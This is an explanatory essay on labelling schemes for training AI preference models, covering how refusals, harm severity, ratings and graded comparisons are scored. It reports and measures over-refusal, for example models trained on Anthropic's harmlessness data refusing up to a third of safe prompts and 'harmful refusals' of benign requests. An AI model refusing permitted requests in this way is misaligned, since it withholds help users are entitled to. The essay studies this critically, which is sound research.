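A polite refusal is hard to grade under most definitions because it does no harm but also doesn't do what the user asked. Suppose a scheme has three levels, unhelpful (−1), neutral (0) and helpful (1), and a user asks for something dangerous. The assistant can either refuse or give a vague partial answer, and annotators grade the partial answer as neutral. Which response training favours then depends on how the levels are defined. If a refusal counts as unhelpful, training favours the partial answer. If it counts as neutral, training favours neither. If "helpful" means the best response that an assistant should give to such a request, the refusal counts as helpful and training favours it.

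HelpSteer's definitions don't mention refusals. Read literally, they put a bare refusal at 0 for helpfulness, or perhaps 1 if it offers something usable, and at 0 for correctness, because the response doesn't attempt the task. It could still get a 4 for coherence. This matters little for HelpSteer's own prompts, which are mainly ordinary tasks such as summarizing and rewriting. But a developer who reused the helpfulness scale for dangerous requests would teach the preference model to score good bomb-making instructions 4 and a refusal 0.

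The safety label in PKU-SafeRLHF has the opposite bias. A safe response to a dangerous request counts as safe, so a refusal always gets the best label, even when the request is harmless, such as one for a pancake recipe. An assistant that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, which is one reason to collect a helpfulness label too.

How helpful a refusal is ranked in the dataset depends on what else the response contains. When a user asks how to hurt people with sulfuric acid, a refusal that explains the danger and gives first-aid advice ranks above "Sorry, I can't help you" under the guidelines. In Ji and colleagues' example about obtaining poison, a bare refusal is safer, but the answer that complies is more helpful. In their bribery example, however, the response that warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer is ranked both more helpful and more harmless than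 the one that explains how to hide the bribe. A preference model trained on such pairs can learn that a good refusal doesn't have to be less helpful than an answer that complies.

Schemes for measuring refusals differ in what they count as one. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of unsafe requests, has annotators choose "compliance" if a response contains substantial content that resolves the request, and "refusal" in all other cases, including nonsense. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) uses 296 requests from the same benchmark but counts an answer as a refusal only if it withholds harmful help through an explicit refusal or an effective safe redirection. It labels degenerate repetition separately. A model that answered every request by repeating one word would have a 100% refusal rate under the older definition and 0% under the newer one, so training that rewarded refusals under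 the older definition would also reward this failure.

Under the newer scheme, an answer that gives usable harmful help counts as harmful, regardless of any refusal phrases around it. This rule covers answers that apologize, warn the user and then give the instructions anyway. Without it, an annotator who skims the first sentence could easily label such an answer a refusal.

Some refusals are themselves harmful. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of the safeguards in Meta's Llama 2, uses five labels: answer, partial answer, failure to answer, refusal and harmful refusal. The last applies when a model refuses because it associates a harmless prompt, such as one about boarding a plane, with something harmful. This label rightly counts needless refusal against the model, but it is laborious to apply because the two kinds of refusal often look identical.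 Annotators spent most of their discussion telling them apart.

Developers can also label the form of a response and decide later how to score it. A rubric in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has lettered categories that distinguish refusals with reasons, partial refusals, and non-refusals with or without harmful content. Because the categories don't indicate whether refusing was right, a developer can score the same category positively on dangerous requests and negatively on harmless ones, and can change those scores without relabelling the responses.

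### Forced choices and ways out

Annotators sometimes can't give an honest label. On Anthropic's eight-point scale, a worker who saw no difference still had to prefer one response. PKU-SafeRLHF gives annotators a withdraw button, which they use for incomplete prompts, nearly identical responses, matters of pure taste, and questions that need expert knowledge of subjects such as finance or physics. They also discard a pair from the helpfulness comparison if both responses are incorrect.

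This keeps guesses out of the data, but it also biases the sample, because the missing questions include hard technical ones and ones on which both responses failed. A preference model is then trained on few pairs of bad answers to difficult questions, even though an assistant in training will probably produce many such answers.

A "Not Sure" option leaves a record of the difficulty. *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset on needless refusals, offers it when annotators judge whether a blanket refusal would miss a chance to give useful guidance. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* similarly keeps uncertain answers in the total but counts them as neither refusals nor harmful compliance. The result is that a pile of uncertain labels can't quietly improve either rate. (Whether "not sure" belongs in the middle of a scale is a separate problem.)

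### What a binary label loses

Suppose models A and B each give 1,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe. Model A's unsafe responses are all severe, such as working instructions for a weapon, while model B's are all borderline, such as slightly careless advice about medication.

| Label scheme | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe, with borderline counted as unsafe | 10% unsafe | 10% unsafe |
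| Safe or unsafe, with borderline counted as safe | 10% unsafe | 0% unsafe |
| Safe / borderline / harmful / severe | 90 / 0 / 0 / 10% | 90 / 10 / 0 / 0% |

The models look equally safe under the first binary label, and B looks flawless under the second. Only the four-level label shows what each model does. If we give the four levels penalties of 0, 1, 2 and 3, A's average penalty is 0.3 and B's is 0.1. With penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 10, the averages are 1.0 and 0.1. The size of the gap depends on the penalties, but A's average is higher whenever penalties rise with severity.

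The loss also affects training. If a borderline response and a severe one answer the same prompt, both are "unsafe" under the first binary label, so the pair can't be used as a comparison. A preference model trained on the label alone has the same target for both, so it rewards the assistant for reaching a safe response but not for moving from severe harm to borderline harm.

### How many levels

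One reason to use fewer levels is labour. HelpSteer has five ratings with five levels each, so somebody has to write 25 definitions and annotators have to tell them apart. Another reason is that annotators may not use all the levels they are given.

In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) built a preference model for questions that peer reviewers ask about scientific papers. In a pilot, expert annotators rated questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through the annotation, more than 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5. The researchers switched to yes-or-no labels for each criterion to reduce ambiguity and keep annotators consistent.

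That was a reasonable decision for their task, but I wouldn't generalize far from it. The material may already have been polarized. In the later yes-or-no evaluation, one of the models passed each criterion no more than 2% of the time, while the human questions passed about half the time. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators, by contrast, put nearly three-quarters of unsafe pairs in the middle level. Sharma and colleagues also still end up with a four-level score, because they add the three yes-or-no labels into a total from 0 to 3, and each point has a clear meaning.

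Fewer levels also raise agreement, but the gain can be small. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, has nine AI judgements for each of 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion. Any two judgements of the same pair agreed 94.1% of the time on whether the response satisfied the criterion, and 92.3% of the time when the judges also had to separate "contradicted" from merely "unsatisfied". With the extra level, chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.836 to 0.819. Merging levels can never lower raw agreement, because two judges who chose the same fine level also share the coarse one. High raw agreement therefore doesn't show that a scheme is useful, since even a scheme with a single level would have perfect agreement.

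In graded comparisons, more levels can bring each label closer to the truth, so a preference model can learn as much from fewer labels. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to B, so the ideal label is 0.7. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If annotators can also choose 0.5, and 40% choose 1 while 60% choose 0.5, the average is still 0.7 but the variance is only 0.06. With steps of a quarter, 80% could choose 0.75 and 20% could choose 0.5, which lowers the variance to 0.01.

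In Liu and colleagues' experiments, preference models learned best from five levels, then three, then two, as predicted, on both familiar and new kinds of data. However, the labels came from a model that stood in for people's true preferences. The calculation above assumes that finer labels are still right on average. Simulated annotators can meet that condition by design, but real annotators may not, because each may have their own idea of what "slightly better" means.

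In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, who rated responses on five-point scales and gave 5,475 toxicity ratings. They made three versions of these ratings, one with the original five levels, one with three (disagree, neutral, agree) and one with two, which left out the neutral ratings. They trained seven language models on each version with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate preference model. The estimated effect on toxicity was −0.242 with five levels, −0.225 with three and −0.198 with two.

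Five levels reduced toxicity about 22% more than two did. This is decent evidence against discarding detail that annotators have already given, but weaker evidence about which scale to show them, because they all saw the same five points. The binary version also had less data because it left out the neutral ratings, so some of its disadvantage may come from that rather than from merging the other levels.

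Guard models seem to benefit from finer labels too. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares several ways to train guard models for text and images. Switching from binary to five-level safety labels brought the largest gain, and treating the levels as ordered with soft boundaries added a smaller one.

The clearest evidence against finer scales comes from reinforcement learning experiments in which *CoRPO* (2025) compares rewards of −2, −1, 1 and 2 with whole numbers from 0 to 10. On familiar tasks, the average result over 16 attempts was 0.56 with the four-level reward and 0.37 with the finer one, though the share of tasks with at least one success in 16 attempts was slightly lower, at 0.83 compared with 0.85. The paper's explanation is that small amounts of partial credit gave the model too weak a signal. But the four-level scale also has negative numbers and no midpoint, so the number of levels wasn't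 the only difference. In any case, a developer could collect fine labels and merge them for the reward, which is much easier than splitting coarse labels afterwards.

### The numbers AI judges see

The evidence is mixed on whether finer scales are better for AI judges, even though they don't get tired of a 100-point scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human and average AI score, measured by an intraclass correlation that is 1 when the scores are identical, was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100.

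The number of levels does not seem to explain this result, since the middle scale came last. Both groups could give fractions on every scale, so the experiment varied the range of the numbers, not how finely anyone could grade. The best scale also changed with the task. The 0–5 scale did best on four of the six benchmarks, 0–100 on one about similarity of meaning, and 0–10 on open-ended questions. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items.

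More worryingly, each AI judge's scores changed with the scale given in the prompt, even after conversion to a common range. A judge's scores on the three scales agreed at about 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for open-ended questions, which are closer to what a helpfulness label is meant to measure.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer models on more than 1,000 sentences that people had rated from 1 to 7 for sentiment or toxicity. The models used two coarser scales, 1 to 7 and −3 to 3, and two finer ones, 0 to 1 with decimals and 0 to 100. After conversion to the 1–7 range, the average error was 0.55 points on the coarser scales and 0.44 on the finer ones.

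Some of that difference comes from how the levels are numbered, not how many there are. The scales from 1 to 7 and from −3 to 3 have the same number of levels, yet judges using the second overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges read zero as "neutral" and not as the midpoint of the scale. A judge who takes zero to mean no toxicity would be unlikely to give a mildly rude sentence a −2. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, but the typical difference was 0.07 when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded. Longer prompts that explained the values and gave more examples also reduced the problem.

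Merging an AI judge's levels after the fact can distort results as well. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well AI judges assess other models' use of software tools, with verdicts of 0, 0.5 or 1. Converting the verdicts to binary produced a ranking of the judges that had almost no relation to the original one (a rank correlation of 0.03). The conversion replaced every 0.5 with the correct verdict, so a judge that always gave 0.5 would have scored 100%, and the judges that gave it most often gained the most. GPT-5.4, which gave 0.5 in 28% of cases, rose by 11.9 percentage points.

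## Rating each response or comparing two

An annotator who rates a response has to hold it against a standard, while an annotator who compares two responses only has to hold them against each other. Each format therefore leaves something out. Suppose an annotator sees three pairs of responses, each pair answering a different prompt:

| Pair | Rating of A | Rating of B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
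| Both good | 5 | 4 | A is better |
| Both bad | 2 | 1 | A is better |
| Both middling, A a little clearer | 3 | 3 | A is better |

The comparisons are the same in every row, so they don't show that both responses in the second pair are unacceptable. The ratings don't show the annotator's preference in the third pair because the scale is too coarse to record it. A finer scale might reveal that preference. But a graded comparison wouldn't help with the second pair, since one response can be "slightly better" whether both are good or both are bad.

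### Pairs with no good response

The 2022 Anthropic data shows how common pairs of bad responses can be. In the harmlessness part, the "chosen" response is the one that crowdworkers did not mark as more harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked how good these chosen responses were. They read 400 conversations to work out a set of labels, then applied them to a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 chosen responses.

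| Label | Definition, in short | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Harmless only because the model failed: it wrote nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or voices harmful opinions, but the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

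Fewer than one in eight chosen responses were what a developer would want from a safe assistant.

The crowdworkers answered the question they were asked, so their choices weren't necessarily mistakes. A pair of harmful responses can still teach a preference model which of the two is worse. Problems arise when someone assumes that a chosen response is a good one. A common recipe first trains a language model to imitate the chosen responses, then trains it on the comparisons. With this data, about 44% of the responses the model learns to imitate in the first step are harmful, and another 44% are failures.

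Comparisons can also teach a preference model that confusion is safe, if a confused reply usually beats a harmful one. An assistant can then earn a high harmlessness score by not understanding the question. To learn that a good refusal is even better, the preference model needs pairs in which a good refusal beats a failure. At most 11.8% of the pairs can be of that kind, because the chosen response must be acceptable.

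Chehbouni and colleagues looked for this effect in three older language models without extensive safety training: GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They trained each on the helpfulness data alone and, separately, on the full dataset, using imitation followed by direct preference optimization. They tested the models on XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts that measures needless refusals. When trained on the helpfulness data alone, GPT-2 refused about 0.1% of each kind of prompt. When trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of the unsafe prompts, but also 34% of the safe ones. With the full dataset, the other two models refused 44% and 63% of the unsafe prompts, and 16% and 26% of the safe ones.

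The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. Some of these outputs were apologies for not understanding the question. The test counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so part of the apparent gain in safety probably comes from counting these apologies as refusals.

Some of the damage came from the prompts rather than the labels. The harmlessness prompts mention some groups much more often than the helpfulness prompts do, and the same GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans but only 20% of those about older people. When the researchers removed every training example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals of safe prompts fell for almost all the groups. Better labels on the same prompts might have left much of this problem unsolved.

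The researchers labelled the audited conversations themselves, and labelled each one only once, so we can't know how often a second person would have called a clumsy refusal "acceptable" instead of "unhelpful". But even if a quarter of the unhelpful responses were moved to the acceptable group, that group would only grow to about 23%. The share of harmful responses is also large enough that a simple harmful-or-harmless label on each response would have exposed the problem during collection.

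### A zero point for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected both harmlessness labels for individual responses and comparisons between responses. Their annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it harmless only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

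In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal consequences. Response B gives a complete, well-organized answer. B wins the comparison on helpfulness, and A wins on harmlessness. Each response also gets a sign $s$, which is −1 for A because it is harmless and +1 for B because it is harmful.

The harmlessness labels train a *cost model*, which is a preference model turned upside down: a higher score means a more harmful response. Let $C_m$ be the cost of the more harmful response in a pair and $C_l$ the cost of the less harmful one, with signs $s_m$ and $s_l$. The loss for the pair is

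$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log \sigma(C_m - C_l) \;-\; \log \sigma(s_m C_m) \;-\; \log \sigma(s_l C_l)$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the cost of the more harmful response above that of the less harmful one. The other two terms classify each response by pushing its cost above zero if it is harmful and below zero if it is harmless.

Suppose annotators have marked two responses as harmful, and the model gives them costs of 3 and 2, in the right order. The ranking term is 0.31 and the classification terms are 0.05 and 0.13, for a total of 0.49. Subtracting 5 from both costs makes them −2 and −3. The ranking term is still 0.31, because the difference hasn't changed, but the classification terms rise to 2.13 and 3.05 and the total to 5.49. The joint loss is therefore much lower for the first set of costs, in which both responses count as harmful.

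Dai and colleagues show that the classification terms are really comparisons too. Imagine a response that sits exactly on the border between harmful and harmless, and fix its cost at zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a response with cost $C$ is more harmful than this imaginary one is $\sigma(C - 0)$, which is what the classification term contains. Each sign is therefore the result of a comparison with the borderline response, and nobody has to write that response or know what it contains. (Rho and Lee's option to reject every response, with its score set at zero, works on the same principle.)

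A developer can then require costs to stay below zero while training the assistant to be as helpful as possible.

In tests, the cost models from three rounds of training put between 74% and 76% of pairs in the right order. They got the sign right for 96% of responses in the first round and about 85% in the next two, for which researchers had added prompts written to defeat the assistant's safeguards. Deciding whether a response is harmful was apparently easier than deciding which of two is worse. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since always guessing the more common sign could score above 50%.)

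The sign alone isn't enough, though. When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, the assistant's harmlessness improved much less. The ranking term likely helps because it separates mild harm from severe harm, which binary labels don't do. With the joint loss, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53% to 2.5% over the three rounds, though that drop reflects the whole procedure, not just the cost model.

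The repair also covers only half of what the audit found. A sign would flag the 43.7% of chosen responses that were harmful, but it would label the 44.5% that were failures −1, or harmless, because nonsense does no harm. Only a helpfulness label can count against them. In Safe RLHF, the helpfulness model learns only from comparisons, so it has no zero point and can't show that two responses are both useless. A second sign, marking whether each response is helpful enough, would fix this.

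### Pairs with equal ratings

Testing what ratings miss requires both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for a successor to Nvidia's HelpSteer. Annotators first rated both responses to a prompt on HelpSteer's five scales, then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice. The researchers left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences.

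A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that choosing the better response would be pointless. Wang and colleagues excluded these labels from the comparison data because they don't rank one response above the other.

Three to five annotators judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three closest judgements and rounded the result, so a pair usually scored zero when annotators preferred different responses. They dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement. For training, they also removed the pairs that scored zero, which left 7,118.

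The two formats mostly agreed. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference, and in 93.4% of the strong preferences, the ratings differed by three or four levels. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A preference model trained on the ratings would have the same target for both of those responses.

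Some of the 45.5% may reflect annotators consistently applying a rule about length rather than a difference in quality. Under the guidelines, annotators were to weigh instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if everything else was equal. They couldn't choose a tie.

An earlier experiment did allow ties. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, independently, comparisons of the same responses. They converted the ratings into comparisons and found that the two formats gave different verdicts on about 60% of pairs. Their results for 500 pairs judged by people break down as follows:

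| Ratings and comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| Equal ratings, but one response preferred | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but "equal" in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons directly contradicted each other in only about one pair in seven. In most of the other mismatches, annotators marked a difference in one format but not the other. Comparisons were more sensitive overall, but 17.5% of pairs received different ratings and were still judged equal when compared. Ordinary disagreement between annotators explains part of the mismatch. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others only 63% of the time.

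People also seem to judge different things in the two formats. In one case, annotators comparing two responses preferred the dense one because the other was dull. When rating them, annotators marked the dense response down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions, and gave the dull one an average score. Converting ratings into comparisons may therefore produce different preferences from the ones annotators would have expressed directly. Wang and colleagues report that in their early experiments, comparisons made from ratings were rather poor for training Bradley–Terry models.

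### Which labels train the better preference model

Because HelpSteer2-Preference has both labels for the same prompts and responses, it allowed the first direct test of this question. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and tested them on RewardBench. This benchmark has 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response, and a preference model passes a task if it scores the better one higher. These were the results in October 2024:

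| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, with strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons | 93.7 |

A further step, extrapolating the change between the first and second stages of training, raised the last score to 94.1 and put the model at the top of a leaderboard of more than 140 models. The scores are now only of historical interest as a measure of quality, but they are still useful for comparing label formats. Ratings and comparisons did equally well, since the gap of 0.3 is smaller than the standard error of about half a point. Using both brought a larger but still modest gain. That gain depended on how the second stage used the strength of preference, since two other losses brought no gain over the ratings alone.

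RewardBench tests the order of the scores but ignores their scale. The model trained on ratings gives scores that typically stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the rating scale, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The best combined model started as this ratings model, but after a second stage of training, its scores on the benchmark's responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. The second stage improved the order of the scores but lost the original scale. The joint loss in Safe RLHF should be less prone to this, because its classification terms hold the zero point in place while the ranking term trains the order.

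The format of a test can affect which labels look better. Bansal and colleagues trained one preference model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each model to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model, then measured how often the picks beat a reference model's responses. When people judged by comparing, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained one by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained model improved it by 4.3 points and the ratings-trained one by 5.0. The models are old and the difference is small when people judged by rating, but the larger difference when they judged by comparing is a reason to be careful with benchmarks made entirely of comparisons.

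### How differently people use a scale

Another weakness of ratings is that one annotator's 3 may be another's 4. The clearest measurements come from a study of aesthetic judgement rather than AI safety. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five for each of three genres. Each group rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, the same specialists compared 612 pairs of these paintings.

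The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everybody ranks the items identically, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality. Zhao and colleagues report that this advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgements, though quantity could explain part of the original difference, because each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert but received only one rating. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the 612 pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% when their ratings were converted into comparisons of the same pairs.

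The experts disagreed because they used the scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. All of them had studied reference paintings for each level and could look at them again while rating. Examples evidently don't remove such differences, though better ones in the guidelines might narrow them.

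The exact figures may not apply to AI responses, because taste in painting is unusually subjective and comparing generally had the largest advantage for the least tangible qualities. Raters should differ less in how they score a factual error in a medical answer, but they can still interpret the levels of a helpfulness scale quite differently.

If one strict annotator rates both responses to a prompt, the strictness lowers both scores and disappears from the difference between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analysed this effect mathematically. They treat the expected rating of response $a$ to prompt $x$ as

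$$r(x,a) = f(x,a) + b(x)$$

where $f$ is the part the model is supposed to learn and $b$ is a shift that affects every response to the prompt equally. Developers who have ratings can train a model to predict the ratings themselves or the differences between ratings for the same prompt. Say two responses to a tax question get a 3 and a 2, while two equally good responses to a request for a poem get a 5 and a 4. A model that predicts ratings has to account for the two-point shift between the prompts. A model that predicts differences sees a gap of 1 both times.

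Lee and colleagues prove that neither method is always better. Taking differences removes the error caused by the shift but can make the estimates noisier. In their simulations, predicting the ratings worked better when there was no shift and few pairs contained a real difference in quality. As the shift grew, predicting differences became the better method.

They also tested both methods on 1,000 prompts with 1,000 responses each, using scores from existing preference models as the ratings. Predicting differences was clearly better once the training data had at least 64 labelled responses per prompt. With 512, the gap between the responses it selected and the best available ones was 10% to 24% smaller than with the other method. Human-labelled datasets rarely have close to that many responses per prompt. HelpSteer2-Preference has two and Safe RLHF has three to six, so the experiment doesn't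 show which method suits them.

The model also leaves out annotators who use only 1s and 5s. Subtraction cancels an annotator's strictness, but not this habit, which makes the differences between scores larger. The model also ignores the possibility that the tax answers got low ratings because they really were worse, in which case subtraction removes that information along with the annotator's strictness.

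Zhao and colleagues deal with this by using comparisons to order the paintings and ratings to anchor the scale from 1 to 5. The anchors are a few paintings on whose ratings the experts nearly agreed. Final scores calculated by two methods differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them.

Experts in that study spent roughly 108 hours comparing paintings and 7 hours rating them, mostly because 50 paintings make so many pairs. The median time was 21 to 28 seconds to compare a pair and 12 to 46 seconds to rate a painting, depending on the expert. For a prompt with two responses, comparing them should therefore take no longer than rating both, and often less time.

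### Ratings and comparisons from AI graders

For AI graders, sensitivity to small differences can be a drawback. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open language models judge pairs of responses, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, without meaning to improve its substance. The graders switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when comparing the two responses, but in only 9% when scoring each response from 1 to 7.

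In another test, both responses followed all the formatting instructions that the graders were supposed to check, so neither should have won. When the graders rated each response separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the two, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt offered that option. Graders making a comparison can thus prefer one of two equally rated responses even when the responses don't differ in any relevant way.

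Some of the ratings' robustness may be insensitivity, since a grader that gave everything a 7 would never change its ratings. The result also doesn't carry over directly to the human preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference. But it is a good reason to check, when an AI grader prefers one of two equally rated responses, how the winners differ from the losers. If the winners are mainly longer or more confident, the extra detail in the comparisons will teach a preference model to favor length or confidence instead of quality.

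Cost matters more for AI graders than for people, because a grader may have to judge every response the assistant writes during training. Comparing each of $G$ responses with every other takes $G(G-1)/2$ judgements, or 120 for 16 responses, and twice as many if the grader sees each pair in both orders. Scoring them takes 16. For this reason, *Think Before You Score* (2026), which describes a preference model for generated images, uses scores for single images as the reward and comparisons only to sharpen the preference model beforehand. (A Bradley–Terry model avoids the cost in the same way, since it learns from pairs but scores one response at a time.)

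The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) goes further and drops comparisons from the default training of its preference models. The developers trained one preference model on human scores and another on human comparisons, then used each to train an image generator. They preferred the images from the first and attributed the difference to scores recording how good an image is, rather than only which of two is better. However, their published evidence is a set of sample images. An obvious flaw in a picture may also be easier to score consistently than the harm in a paragraph of advice.

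## How graded comparisons enter the training loss

In HelpSteer2-Preference, adding comparisons to ratings improved the preference model only when the training loss used the strength of each preference in a particular way. To see how losses can differ, suppose annotators found response A slightly better than response B in one pair and much better in another. Suppose also that, partway through training, the preference model scores A 1 point above B in both pairs.

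The plain Bradley–Terry loss ignores strength, so it is 0.31 for both pairs. Three common alternatives attach a number to each level. With $\Delta$ for the preferred response's score minus the other one's, they are:

$$\text{margin:}\quad -\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

$$\text{scaled:}\quad -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

$$\text{soft label:}\quad -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The margin loss comes from Meta's Llama 2, whose developers tried margins of 0 for "negligibly better", 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "significantly better". Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss with HelpSteer2-Preference, where $m$ is 1, 2 or 3. Soft labels turn each level into a probability $p$ that A is the better response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this method to Apple's developers and gives example values of $p$ for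 four levels: 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95.

The table shows how each loss treats the two pairs, with $m$ set to 1 and 3, and $p$ to 0.75 and 0.95. The "push" is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed, and measures how strongly a training step widens the gap.

| Loss | "Slightly better": loss | "Slightly better": push | "Much better": loss | "Much better": push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
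| Margin | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Scaled | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Soft label | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

A pair's gradient matters more than its loss, because the gradient determines how training updates the model. For instance, soft labels give the "slightly better" pair the higher loss but only a small gradient.

### What the numbers assume

The margin loss treats a gap of $\Delta$ as if it were $\Delta - m$. A "slightly better" pair with a gap of 1 is therefore treated as a tie, and a "much better" pair with the same gap is treated as if the model had ranked it wrongly. This assumes every step up the scale is worth the same number of score points.

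The margin loss also distorts the probabilities that the scores are supposed to express. In the example where 73 of 100 annotators chose the same response, the plain loss settles on a gap of 1, which correctly predicts 73%. With the same 73 to 27 split, the margin loss settles on a gap of about 1.6 and predicts 84% if all 100 mark their preference as slight. If all 100 call their preferred response much better, it settles on a gap of 3.5 and predicts 97%.

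The scaled loss counts a "much better" as three votes and a "slightly better" as one, without specifying how large the gap should be. If seven annotators find A slightly better and three find B much better, B wins by nine votes to seven. When all preferences are equally strong, the weights cancel and the gap settles at the same size as under the plain loss. Strength then affects only how fast the model gets there.

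With soft labels, each level has a target gap. Probabilities of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 correspond to gaps of 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94. Although the probabilities are equally spaced, the step between the two largest gaps is more than twice the step between the two smallest. The soft-label loss is the only one in the table that can narrow the gap between two responses already in the right order. For example, if the gap in the "slightly better" pair were 2, which predicts 88%, a soft label of 0.75 would reduce it toward 1.10.

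Annotation guidelines don't determine the right numerical spacing between grades. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators may choose "slightly better" only if the responses are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well, so the preference may rest on minor differences in clarity or formatting. They should choose "much better" when one response is correct and the other isn't. The scale therefore runs from differences of style to differences of substance, but nothing in those definitions implies that "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better".

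### Margin and scaled losses compared

Wang and colleagues prefer the scaled loss because the margin loss penalizes pairs that the model already ranks correctly, like the "much better" pair with a loss of 2.13. They worry that this could pull the model away from correct predictions. The scaled loss also penalizes serious mistakes more. If the model scores the much better response 3 points below the other one, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00. The gradients differ by a larger ratio, with sizes of 2.86 for the scaled loss and 1.00 for the margin loss.

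They also expect the scaled loss to be more robust to annotators' errors, since annotators are more likely to pick the wrong response when the two are close, and those labels carry the least weight. That seems right for careless mistakes about similar responses, but a mistaken "much better" label carries three times the weight.

They tested the losses on RewardBench, both from scratch and starting from the preference model they had trained on ratings, which scored 93.0 on its own:

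| Loss | From scratch | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss came first both times, by 1.2 and 0.7 points. Those leads are less secure than they look. The researchers tried three learning rates for each loss and reported the saved version of the model that scored highest on RewardBench itself, so every score in the table partly reflects luck.

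The plain and margin losses tied overall, but their scores differed by category. When trained from scratch, the model scored higher with the margin loss on safety, where it has to choose between refusing an unsafe request and complying (94.6, up from 90.5). It scored lower on reasoning (94.8, down from 97.9).

The scaled loss added little when Wang and colleagues trained assistants directly on the comparisons, without a preference model. They adapted all three losses to direct preference optimization and tested the resulting assistants on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The assistants scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with the margin loss and 52.9 with the scaled loss, and each score has an uncertainty of about 3 points.

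### Learning the distances from the data

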